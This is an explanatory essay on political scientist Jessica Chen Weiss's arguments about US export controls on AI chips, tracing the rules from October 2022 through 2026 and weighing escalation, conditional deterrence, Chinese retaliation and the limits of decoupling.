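# Jessica Chen Weiss on US chip controls and the technology rivalry with China

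## Who is Jessica Chen Weiss, and what were the October 2022 chip rules?

Jessica Chen Weiss is an American political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism and foreign policy. She teaches at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) and advised the US State Department in 2021 and 2022. Since then she has argued in essays and interviews against zero-sum competition with China, in which each side counts the other's gain as its own loss. Part of her argument concerns technology, and the policy most at issue is US export controls on computer chips. Export controls are government rules that forbid selling certain goods, software or services abroad, or require a licence to do so. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department used them to restrict China's access to the advanced chips that companies use to build AI, and to the equipment needed to make them.

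### Weiss's career

Weiss grew up in Seattle, studied at Stanford and took her doctorate at the University of California, San Diego. Her dissertation became *Powerful Patriots* (2014), a book about street protests in China against Japan, the United States and other countries. According to USC's *Nationalist Protest in China’s Foreign Relations*, a notice for a talk she gave on the book, she traced dozens of cases between 1985 and 2012, including protests that the government prevented. In more than 14 months of field research, she interviewed over 170 activists, protesters, officials and analysts in China, Japan and the United States. She argues that the government's handling of protests affects its bargaining with other countries. Letting angry crowds gather makes it harder for the government to back down later, and foreign diplomats can see that. If it stops a protest instead, they can tell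 that it would like to compromise.

Weiss taught at Yale and then at Cornell. From August 2021 to July 2022 she was senior adviser to the Policy Planning Staff, which works on long-range strategy for the Secretary of State. She held the post through a fellowship that places tenured academics in government, and had left by the time the chip rules came out on 7 October 2022. "The China Trap", her best-known essay, ran in *Foreign Affairs* shortly before the rules, in the September/October 2022 issue. Her opinion piece in the *New York Times* followed on 19 October.

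In July 2024 Weiss moved to SAIS as the David M. Lampton Professor of China Studies and director of a new institute, according to Columbia SIPA's *Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace, Renowned China Experts, to Join SAIS*. She is the founding faculty director of the institute, which is called the Institute for America, China, and the Future of Global Affairs (ACF). Columbia SIPA's *CWP alum Jessica Chen Weiss Launches the SAIS Institute* (2025) describes the programme for ACF's opening event, which included sessions on the Chinese economy and on AI, and a report called "Getting China Right at Home". ACF brings together academics, former officials and business people, so a position taken at one of its events is not necessarily hers.

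Weiss writes about strategy and Chinese politics. The *Essays and Op-Eds* page of her website lists articles on Taiwan, nationalism, ideology and the management of the relationship with Washington, but no title there is about semiconductors. Some of her academic work is on how threats succeed or fail, including *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss, 2025), which deals with threats in international crises. Her *Foreign Affairs* essay on how far China dominates critical minerals comes closer to supply chains. She does not write about chip engineering, and she mentions chips only in passing, in pieces on broader subjects. Her next book, *What China Wants*, is due in 2027.

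### Why chips matter for AI

In AI, "compute" means the processing power, mostly from advanced chips, needed to train and run models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting an enormous quantity of numbers until the model's output improves. Much of that arithmetic can happen at the same time. Graphics processing units, which Nvidia developed for computer games, do many calculations in parallel, so they are much better suited to this work than ordinary processors.

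Large models need many such chips working together, so how fast the chips exchange data matters as well as how fast each one runs. The chips are also very hard to make. They contain billions of transistors, only a few companies can manufacture them, and they depend on specialised memory that is itself scarce, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explained. The US government can control advanced chips more easily than research papers or code because the chips come from a handful of factories that rely on American tools.

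### The rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rules. Its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), set out restrictions on AI chips, on goods for Chinese supercomputers, on chipmaking equipment and on certain foreign-made products that rely on US technology.

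The rules required a licence to sell a chip to China if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Gregory Allen gave these figures in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The second condition limited the rule to the kind of chips that developers wire together in data centres to train large models, so a powerful chip for a games console stayed legal to sell. Sellers could apply for a licence, but officials told them to expect a refusal, so in practice the requirement worked as a ban. It applied to every buyer operating in China, even an American company with a data centre there.

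The equipment controls worked by what a factory produced. They covered tools bound for plants in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips (the kind that do the calculating) of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer, with non-planar transistors;
- working-memory chips, called DRAM, at 18 nanometres or less;
- storage chips, called NAND flash, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while the Bureau would judge those for multinationals' plants case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support production at such plants, which mattered because chipmaking machines need constant servicing by their makers. The rules also restricted parts that Chinese firms might use to build their own machines.

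The threshold for logic chips was set at about the level China had already reached. SMIC, China's most advanced manufacturer of logic chips, had only that year begun mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. Allen concluded that Washington was no longer trying only to keep China two generations behind and now wanted to push its chipmaking below the level it had already reached.

American law would not ordinarily cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes for a Chinese customer. To restrict such chips, the Bureau used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with certain American software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so a Chinese company could no longer design a high-end AI chip and have it made overseas. The restriction covered a wider range of foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations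 already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign parties that need special licences.

The controls made more sense together than separately. In early September, Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD had disclosed that the government was stopping sales of their top chips to China, and critics pointed out that this would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. Allen thought this reasoning was sound but incomplete. Under the October rules, even a Chinese designer with plenty of customers would have trouble finding a factory abroad to make its chips, and a Chinese factory would have trouble getting the machines to make them. The equipment rules took effect immediately, the limits on Americans' support for Chinese plants on 12 October, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October.

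### The stated purpose

To justify the rules, the Bureau wrote that China used these chips and supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, speed up military planning and decision-making, run autonomous military systems and commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, added that China was using its computing capacity to monitor its citizens.

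Yet most of the buyers were civilian companies. Allen said the rules were broad because of "military-civil fusion", China's policy of making the best commercial technology available to its armed forces, and because narrower restrictions had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university then bought the processors through shell companies and kept building leading supercomputers with them. In Allen's view, by 2022 the Biden administration had given up trying to block sales to the Chinese military while allowing them to Chinese businesses.

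Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced a broader change of aim three weeks before the rules. In a speech to a technology summit on 16 September 2022, published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he said that the United States had long followed a "sliding scale" in certain key technologies, trying only to stay a couple of generations ahead. He said that this no longer suited the times, and that in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The United States had been willing to let China advance so long as it advanced too, but the new aim meant holding back Chinese progress in these chips, whether or not a particular chip was going to the army. Sullivan also took the sanctions imposed on Russia earlier that year as evidence that export controls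 could hurt an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces in the field.

The Bureau described its changes as "targeted". Targeted restrictions limit a short list of security-sensitive technologies and leave other exchange open, an approach Biden officials summed up as "small yard, high fence". Decoupling is the broad separation of the US and Chinese economies, or of their technology sectors. Allen, writing for CSIS within days of the announcement, did not think the rules amounted to decoupling yet, though he described them as "actively strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry".

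### US policy from 2023 to December 2026

Chip designers soon worked around the first threshold. Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which kept most of the processing power of its leading chips but exchanged data more slowly and so fell outside the rule. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau dropped the data-exchange test and instead limited processing performance, both in total and per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, to make it harder to route chips through them. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the specialised memory that AI chips need, and on more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

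In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers of access to AI chips and controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

The US then loosened its policy on sales to China itself. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is a powerful processor for training and running AI models, though less advanced than Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In January 2026 the Bureau put the decision into a rule under which it reviews licence applications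 for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, subject to security and supply conditions. The US collects the 25% as a tariff when the chips, which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, enter the United States on their way to China.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the chip generation that includes the H200 in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had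 each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

By then the Chinese government was also limiting the trade. It wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports, which left around 600,000 H200s bound for the mainland stuck in Hong Kong. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

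Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent time on them in data centres in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department filed a rule to control this, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply a significant volume of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau gave familiar reasons, including weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, and added cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

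The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the Bureau's measure of chip speed, across one data centre or several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H200s. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

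The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that they will be diverted. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting conditions. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Chinese companies that want an H200 in China or a large block of restricted chips abroad now depend on a licence that the Bureau will consider case by case.

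The public can comment on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027. Congress is looking mainly at enforcement. Jensen Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive in late November, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had complied with the controls. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that the committee also authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

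## Why does she think such controls risk escalation?

Weiss argues that when one country takes steps to protect itself, it can frighten another into doing the same, until both are less safe. She made this case in general terms in *The China Trap*, which came out online seven weeks before the chip rules. She has written so little about the rules themselves that most of the reasoning about chips has to be inferred from this general argument.

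### The argument of "The China Trap"

Weiss accepts that the United States had reason to worry about China, which had crushed democratic freedoms in Hong Kong, was rapidly expanding its nuclear forces and had condoned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She objects that American officials had become so intent on countering China that they opposed its projects almost by reflex. She gave an example on the Sinica podcast, in an interview The China Project published as *An 'affirmative vision' for U.S.-China relations*. When China set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, Washington encouraged its allies to stay out. The effort failed, and in her view the bank has since behaved much like other development banks.

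Weiss argues that when the United States makes countering China its aim, officials can tell whether a policy hurt China but not whether it achieved anything Americans wanted. In her view, they also have no picture of an acceptable outcome short of total victory. She would judge sanctions, tariffs and military moves by whether they bring about the kind of world the United States wants, a test that a policy could fail even if it set China back.

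According to Weiss, Chinese leaders think Americans will accept a strong China only after a long struggle, and American leaders think they must check Chinese power to keep their own position. Each side takes precautions, which the other reads as hostility and answers with more precautions. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. Ezra Klein, introducing her on The Ezra Klein Show, described it as a spiral of mutual aggression that would leave both countries poorer and less secure. Weiss says the spiral is hard to stop because each government believes the other respects only strength and takes restraint for weakness. In Washington, officials and analysts also worry about looking soft on China, so few argue for easing off.

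In the essay, Weiss mentions export controls only in a list of Trump-era policies that Biden kept, along with tariffs and visa restrictions. Another passage is closer to the later dispute over chips. Biden told Xi in November 2021 that the United States did not want a new Cold War, but Weiss thought later American actions, including efforts to move supply chains out of China, had made this harder to believe.

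Her argument depends on Chinese leaders acting at least partly out of fear. If they intend to push the United States aside whatever Washington does, American restraint will not calm them and may help them. Weiss told Sinica that she was not convinced Xi was set on making China the sole superpower. She also doesn't blame Washington for everything that went wrong. She dates the turn in Chinese policy to 2008, when the financial crisis destroyed Beijing's respect for American economic management, and she thinks China's growing power explains part of its behaviour since. She leaves open how much of the deterioration the spiral explains.

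### What she wrote about the chip rules

Weiss's *New York Times* essay, which the *Star Tribune* reprinted as *America and China don't need to knock each other out to win* (2022), appeared twelve days after the rules. She begins by saying that conflict between the two countries keeps intensifying, and gives two examples. One is the August visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, which China answered with missile tests and live-fire exercises around the island. The other is the chip rules, which she calls "sweeping", though she does not mention chips again.

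She overstates the scope of the rules in her one-sentence summary, writing that no foreign company could sell China advanced chipmaking equipment that used American technology. Rasser and Wolf explained in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that the equipment controls mainly bound American firms, and they expected Japanese and Dutch companies to be able to make substitutes within months.

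Weiss also warns that the rivalry could become an end in itself and push both governments into "maximalist positions meant to thwart each other", at the expense of work on climate change and pandemics. Within China, many people were unhappy with Xi over the zero-COVID policy and the economy. But she argues that as long as he could point to what looked like an American effort to contain China's development, his nationalist appeals would keep winning debates at home and he could dismiss his critics as unpatriotic. She adds that many Chinese who dislike his rule share his view of American sanctions.

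The chip rules gave Xi a good deal of support for the claim that the United States wanted to hold China back. Chinese nationalists were not the only ones who read the rules this way. Rodrik (2022), an economist at Harvard, thought their aim was "nothing less than preventing China's rise as a high-tech power". It is hard to say how much the rules helped Xi, because Weiss cites no polling on Chinese opinion and Xi was already on his way to a third term when they came out.

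In the essay, Weiss never calls for Washington to repeal the rules. She wants both governments to take coordinated but voluntary steps back, starting with military activity around Taiwan. China could send fewer forces across the median line of the Taiwan Strait, and the United States could cut back on symbolic visits. She calls these steps "voluntary bounds on behavior rather than limits on new capabilities". Although the chip rules limit capabilities, she is not judging them here, because she is writing about limits each country would set for itself.

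Three weeks later, before Biden and Xi met in Bali, Weiss (2022) listed the chip ban among Xi's difficulties in *Biden's Chance With China*. He already faced slow growth and public anger over COVID restrictions, and the ban made his modernisation targets harder to reach. Weiss relies on research by the political scientists Taylor Fravel and Andrew Chubb, who found that Chinese leaders tend to be more cautious abroad when they have trouble at home. If that is right, the ban could make Xi more cautious, which is a problem for the idea that controls lead to escalation. Weiss had answered a version of this point on Sinica shortly before the rules were issued. She said that trouble at home does give Beijing a reason to want stability, but that it would be wrong to conclude the United States could safely confront China then. Despite a weak economy, China had just responded to Pelosi's visit with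 more threatening exercises than ever before.

### Conditional threats and assurances

In the *Times* essay, Weiss says the United States and its allies can still influence China "by making punishments and rewards conditional on Chinese behavior". She means threatening to punish a particular act while credibly promising not to punish China if it avoids that act. She traced the idea to Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, in *Sitting down with Jessica Chen Weiss*, a China Focus interview from about the end of 2023.

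A made-up example, not from Weiss, shows how this works. Suppose Beijing is considering an act that Washington wants to prevent. Holding back would leave Beijing 3 units worse off, and the American punishment would leave it 10 units worse off.

| What Washington does | Cost to Beijing of going ahead | Cost of holding back | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes only if Beijing goes ahead | 10 | 3 | Hold back |
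| Punishes either way | 10 | 13 | Go ahead |
| Never punishes | 0 | 3 | Go ahead |

Weiss warned on Sinica against both unconditional punishments and unconditional assurances. Neither gives the other side a reason to moderate its behaviour, because it will be punished or reassured whatever it does.

Beijing has to guess what Washington will do. If the chance of punishment is *p* when Beijing goes ahead and *q* when it holds back, its expected loss is 10*p* from going ahead and 3 + 10*q* from holding back. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.3. If Beijing puts *p* at 0.9 and *q* at 0.8, it expects to lose 9 by going ahead and 11 by holding back. If Washington makes its threat certain, the expected loss from going ahead rises only to 10, and Beijing still goes ahead. If Washington instead gives an assurance that Beijing believes, and *q* falls to 0.4, the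 expected loss from holding back falls to 7 and holding back becomes the better choice.

The chip rules look most like a punishment China would face however it behaved, since they also hit civilian buyers and the Commerce Department named no change in Chinese behaviour that would end them. Weiss has not analysed the rules in these terms, but her general argument implies that they gave Beijing little reason for restraint.

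### Dependence as a restraint over Taiwan

Weiss also told China Focus that economic ties help deter an attack on Taiwan. Chinese leaders want to bring the island under their control, but they also want to build a world-class economy, which still requires foreign technology and markets. A war would put China's access to both at risk. If the United States cuts off that access first, she argues, Beijing has less reason not to attack.

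In the example above, suppose that 8 of the 10 units of punishment would come from losing foreign technology and markets. If Washington has already imposed that loss, it can threaten only 2 more. China would lose 3 by holding back, so it would no longer have enough reason to do so. The October 2022 rules took away only part of China's access, so on this reasoning they weakened the restraint but did not remove it.

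A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) applied the same idea to minerals. As long as China needs American chips, AI models and the dollar-based financial system, it has a strong incentive to keep selling rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons.

China's conduct over Ukraine gives the argument some support. Weiss noted in "The China Trap" that China had mostly complied with sanctions on Russia and had not sent military aid, despite declaring a "no limits" partnership. She thought Beijing was weighing its wish to resist the United States against its need for foreign capital and technology. But Taiwan matters much more to the Communist Party than Ukraine does, so Beijing might not show the same restraint there. Dependence may make war less attractive, but it did not stop China from firing missiles around Taiwan in August 2022, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's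 best chips.

### The objection that chip controls are denial

This argument assumes that Washington is trying to change Beijing's behaviour. Supporters of the chip rules can reply that the aim is to deny China a capability however it behaves. Rasser and Wolf argued in *Lawfare* that China's ability to make advanced chips and supercomputers is a security risk in itself, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use", and that the best course was to freeze that ability where it stood. On this view, offering to lift the controls in return for good behaviour would make no sense, because China could behave well for two years, buy the chips and machines, and still have them when it changed course.

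I think this is right about the controls themselves. A permanent chip ban hurts Beijing equally whether or not it attacks Taiwan, so the ban doesn't affect that choice. But Washington could deny China chips and still make its other threats conditional.

But the objection leaves out two drawbacks of denial. Once the United States has cut off the chips, it can no longer threaten to do so. Beijing may also take the ban as evidence that it will be punished whatever it does, which would make American assurances less believable in other disputes. Washington could reduce the second problem without lifting the ban, for instance by committing not to extend the controls to other goods.

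Rasser and Wolf considered whether the United States should have kept the threat in reserve. The computing power used in the final training run of an AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a later cut-off might have hurt China more. They doubted it, because nobody could forecast Chinese progress reliably and researchers had good reason to look for ways to train models with less compute. A 2023 essay in Foreign Policy described the power to deny China advanced chips as an advantage "whose value is growing exponentially", but predicted that key elements of the policy would backfire.

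Washington has not used the controls only to deny China technology. Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips soon after meeting Xi in 2025. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, described an unwritten bargain behind the two countries' trade truce, in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. Weiss recommends conditional arrangements of this kind, although Washington accepted this one under pressure.

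### Did China want self-sufficiency anyway?

Another objection is that China was trying to end its dependence on foreign technology long before the October 2022 rules. Rasser and Wolf note that Beijing set targets for domestic chip production in 2015 and fell well short of them. In April 2020 Xi told a party commission that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it, to deter foreigners from cutting off its supplies. Schneider wrote in *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*, the month the rules came out, that the Communist Party was already deeply committed to self-reliance.

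China already wanted to rely less on foreign technology before the controls, and American restraint would not have kept it dependent for good. But the controls may have made that goal more urgent. Even Rasser and Wolf, who supported the controls, had "little doubt" that they would strengthen Beijing's wish for self-reliance. They expected China to fail because it lacked the tools, components and skilled people, and thought the controls would worsen those shortages.

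Events in 2026 offer some support for this view. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports, which suggests that the United States cannot preserve Chinese dependence just by offering to sell. But Chinese leaders made that decision after four years of controls, when they had good reason to doubt that the supply would last, so it doesn't show how they would have acted if the controls had never existed.

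### How China has retaliated

China was threatening to use its minerals against American technology restrictions well before 2022. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on its Entity List. Xi visited a rare-earth company that month, and talk of an export ban followed, as ChinaFile's *What Exactly Is the Story with China's Rare Earths?* recounts. Yet China imposed no export controls on rare earths during the 2019–20 trade war, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold*. Since then it has become more willing and more able to use such controls.

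The Chinese response that most closely followed a chip control came in December 2024. On 3 December, the day after Washington added controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. All three are used in chips and weapons.

The rare-earth licensing of 2025 is weaker evidence that chip controls risk escalation. On 4 April China began requiring licences to export seven of the seventeen rare-earth elements. In *Cory Combs Testimony*, Combs (2025) told a congressional commission that China was responding to Trump's tariffs. China had matched the tariffs, but they hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys, so it used the minerals to make up the difference. In the opening of *How China Found Its Most Potent Weapon* (2026), Weiss and Gloria Xiong similarly describe Beijing using its near monopoly to push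 back against Trump's trade war.

Export controls played a larger part in what happened that autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to foreign affiliates of listed companies. Ten days later China announced much wider rare-earth licensing, which Camba (2026), in *The Burn and the Choke*, treats as retaliation. China had another motive, since Trump and Xi were about to meet and the new rules gave China more leverage, as Baskaran noted in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025).

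The design of the October rules supports Weiss's point about mirroring better than their timing does. Foreign companies would have needed Beijing's approval to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) traced this requirement to the American foreign direct product rule, which Washington had used to stop factories abroad from making advanced chips for China. Beijing had copied that method to use against the United States and its allies.

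Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and China suspended the October rules before they took effect but kept the April licensing in force. A year later, American imports of rare earths were nearly 75% below their earlier level, according to a CSIS analysis reported by Newsroom America. Chatham House warned in *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy* (2025) that a shortage of critical minerals could let China deploy the next generation of fighter aircraft first.

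China and the United States continued to impose smaller restrictions on each other during the truce. In June 2026, China imposed export controls on ten American companies after Washington expanded its list of Chinese military enterprises, CNA reported in *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies* (2026). In August, it tightened controls on exports of drone parts in response to measures by two other US agencies. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) quoted the commerce ministry threatening further countermeasures if the US imposed new restrictions.

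New restrictions did follow on 16 November, with the American rule on remote access to chips. The next day China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Under the truce, China had suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November. It could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension expire, but it extended it to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in place. By early December China did not appear to have carried out its threat.

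In a simple spiral, Beijing would have responded more harshly. It may have held back because the truce gave it something to lose, which would fit Weiss's argument for conditional threats. It may also have wanted to keep the threat for later, and the short extension lets it decide again in January. American officials show similar caution. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, predicts that fear of Chinese retaliation will help keep Washington from fully enforcing its technology controls. Retaliation can therefore restrain the two governments as well as provoke them. So far it has stayed economic, and there is little evidence that chip controls have brought the countries closer to the military crisis over Taiwan that Weiss feared most in 2022.

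## Where would she draw the line between decoupling and targeted restrictions?

Weiss supports some restrictions on technology but opposes broad decoupling. She distinguishes the two by asking whether a measure reduces the risks of dealing with China while keeping the benefits for Americans. In her main writings on the subject, she applies this test to batteries, medicines and foreign students, but does not settle which chips or chipmaking machines the United States should withhold.

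### Her test

In April 2022, before the chip rules came out, Jon Bateman asked in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological Decoupling* where the "responsible stopping point" for American restrictions lay. Democrats and Republicans both wanted tighter controls on "strategic" technologies, but it was unclear which technologies those were.

In an October 2023 interview with China Focus, Weiss said she wanted Americans to consider how to reduce the risks of continued economic, technological and scientific exchange while preserving its benefits. She said people too often treated these ties only as weaknesses that China could exploit. She gave the examples of developing affordable cancer drugs and shifting away from fossil fuels, both of which would be hard for the United States without Chinese scientists and manufacturers.

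Weiss (2024) developed the test in *The Case Against the China Consensus*, seven weeks before the presidential election. She argues that neither country can lead in every technology, so each should aim for resilience and deterrence rather than primacy. Because nobody can foresee which technologies will matter most, she thinks the United States needs enough contact with Chinese companies and researchers to notice advances and learn from them. She accepts that buying from a wider range of countries is healthy, but she wants limits on how far Washington goes, because moving supply chains raises prices and because China's dependence on foreign technology helps deter it from war.

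In February 2025 Weiss set out the risks and benefits more fully in her introduction to "Getting China Right at Home", ACF's collection of policy memos. *There Are Dangers to Overestimating China* (Weiss, Nahm and colleagues, 2025) reprints part of that introduction. The risks include theft of intellectual property, Chinese penetration of critical infrastructure, China's growing cyber capabilities and the chance that Beijing will cut off supplies in a crisis. The benefits include American exports to China, Chinese materials and parts for American businesses, and students, academics and entrepreneurs from China who contribute to American science.

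The memos came out of a workshop in October 2024. Some contributors called for an audit of what Americans at home gain and lose from security policies. Others wanted officials to distinguish among Chinese and American organisations by role and level of risk, so as not to treat, for instance, a Chinese city government or private company like the central government. Weiss writes that the collection does not try to present a consensus. She objects to decoupling mainly because of the harm it would cause. The political scientist Henry Farrell is blunter. In *Count the Costs of Cutting Technological Ties with China*, he calls severing technological interdependence an "impossible task" and describes the mood in Washington as "diffuse paranoia".

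Her own examples show how she applies the test:

| Exchange | Benefits she names | Her position |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing Chinese technology for an electric-vehicle factory in the United States | American expertise and a faster shift to electric cars | Allow it |
| Business with Chinese biotech companies | Lifesaving medicines | Count the possible loss of medicines before restricting it |
| Chinese students and researchers | Talent and scientific progress | Welcome them, tailor security rules carefully and reject bans based on national origin |
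| Exports of advanced technology | Innovation by firms in democracies, and Chinese dependence | Protect strategic sectors after weighing the costs |

Batteries, medicines and researchers come to the United States from China, so Americans lose something directly when Washington keeps them out. Advanced chips go from the United States to China, and the benefits of selling them are less direct. Weiss argues that restrictions can make companies in democracies less innovative. She says they can also push Chinese companies towards their own government and domestic suppliers, creating the "juggernaut" that Washington wanted to prevent. A 2026 article in Lawfare makes a similar argument about AI, that tighter export controls make Chinese companies more dependent on the state for resources and more willing to follow its priorities.

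### The case for victory

Matt Pottinger and Mike Gallagher would restrict far more. Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, and Gallagher, a Republican, chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In their 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay *No Substitute for Victory*, they argued that the United States should win the competition with China instead of managing it.

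Pottinger and Gallagher say the United States will have won when China's leaders give up trying to defeat it and its allies, whether by war or cold war, and China's people look for ways of governing that do not rely on repression. They say China is already waging a cold war, so American restraint only signals weakness. Their model is Ronald Reagan, who dropped détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, after Moscow had used it for a decade to build up its forces.

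Pottinger and Gallagher call for "severing China's access to Western technology". They would use the chip controls as a model for export bans in other fields, such as quantum computing and biotechnology. They would also raise tariffs gradually on critical products and stop American investment in more Chinese industries. They see biotechnology as a field that could add to Chinese power, while Weiss wants Washington to consider which medicines Americans might lose.

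In *The Perils of Estrangement*, Weiss and Steinberg (2024) criticize what they call an "illusory appeal to victory" over China. James Steinberg, the dean of SAIS, was deputy secretary of state under President Obama. He and Weiss argue that outside pressure is as likely to strengthen authoritarian rule as to weaken it, and see no reason to expect the leaders of a nuclear power to give up quietly. They want Washington to answer cyberattacks and unfair economic practices with "firm, measured steps", but would also welcome Chinese tourists, businesspeople and students. They warn that allies would not follow a policy of confrontation.

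Pottinger and Gallagher replied in the same exchange, *What Does America Want From China?* (Doshi, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), writing of communist dictatorships that "the more comfortable they are, the more aggressive they become". They added that Weiss and Steinberg had partly conceded this by writing that China's economic troubles and American efforts to become more competitive had created an opportunity for more stable relations.

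This criticism is fair, since Weiss herself has relied on research showing that Chinese leaders tend to be more cautious abroad when they have trouble at home. But the source of the trouble matters, because Xi can blame Washington for a chip ban more easily than for a property slump or his own COVID policy. Weiss and Steinberg also credited American efforts to strengthen the American economy, which need not involve weakening China's. Neither side offers evidence that separates the effects of domestic trouble from those of foreign pressure.

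People who reject victory as an aim can still disagree about how many technologies to restrict. Rush Doshi, who had worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, also criticized Pottinger and Gallagher in the exchange. Much as Weiss would, he warned that Beijing would have little reason for restraint if it thought Washington sought total victory. Yet he listed tighter chip controls among the administration's achievements.

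### Have restrictions driven scientists away?

Weiss worries about a "pyrrhic victory", in which the United States damages its own strengths to thwart China. She used the phrase in the title of a June 2020 article, before the chip rules. Restrictions go too far in this sense when the country loses more from them than it protects.

One sign would be an exodus of scientists. The figure that over 60% of Chinese-born scientists in the United States have considered leaving appears to come from a survey reported in *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023). The survey covered 1,304 scientists "of Chinese descent" with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. This is a slightly different group, because it can include people born in the United States and leaves out researchers in industry.

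The exact figure was 61%, according to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy. SCCEI also reports that 45% of those with federal grants were avoiding new applications. Many more people think about leaving than leave, and most China-born scientists in the US intended to stay. But departures rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China.

The Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2018. It brought more than 20 cases against scientists of Chinese descent, and most ended in acquittals or hung juries, according to Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome*. The department closed the programme in early 2022, partly because people saw it as unfair to Chinese Americans.

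The survey supports Weiss's concern about how security policy treats people, but it cannot show the effects of the chip controls. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *New Report Showcases Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers* (2022) announced the results on 23 September, two weeks before the chip rules. The Forum campaigns for these scientists, and its executive director, Gisela Kusakawa, later contributed to Weiss's collection.

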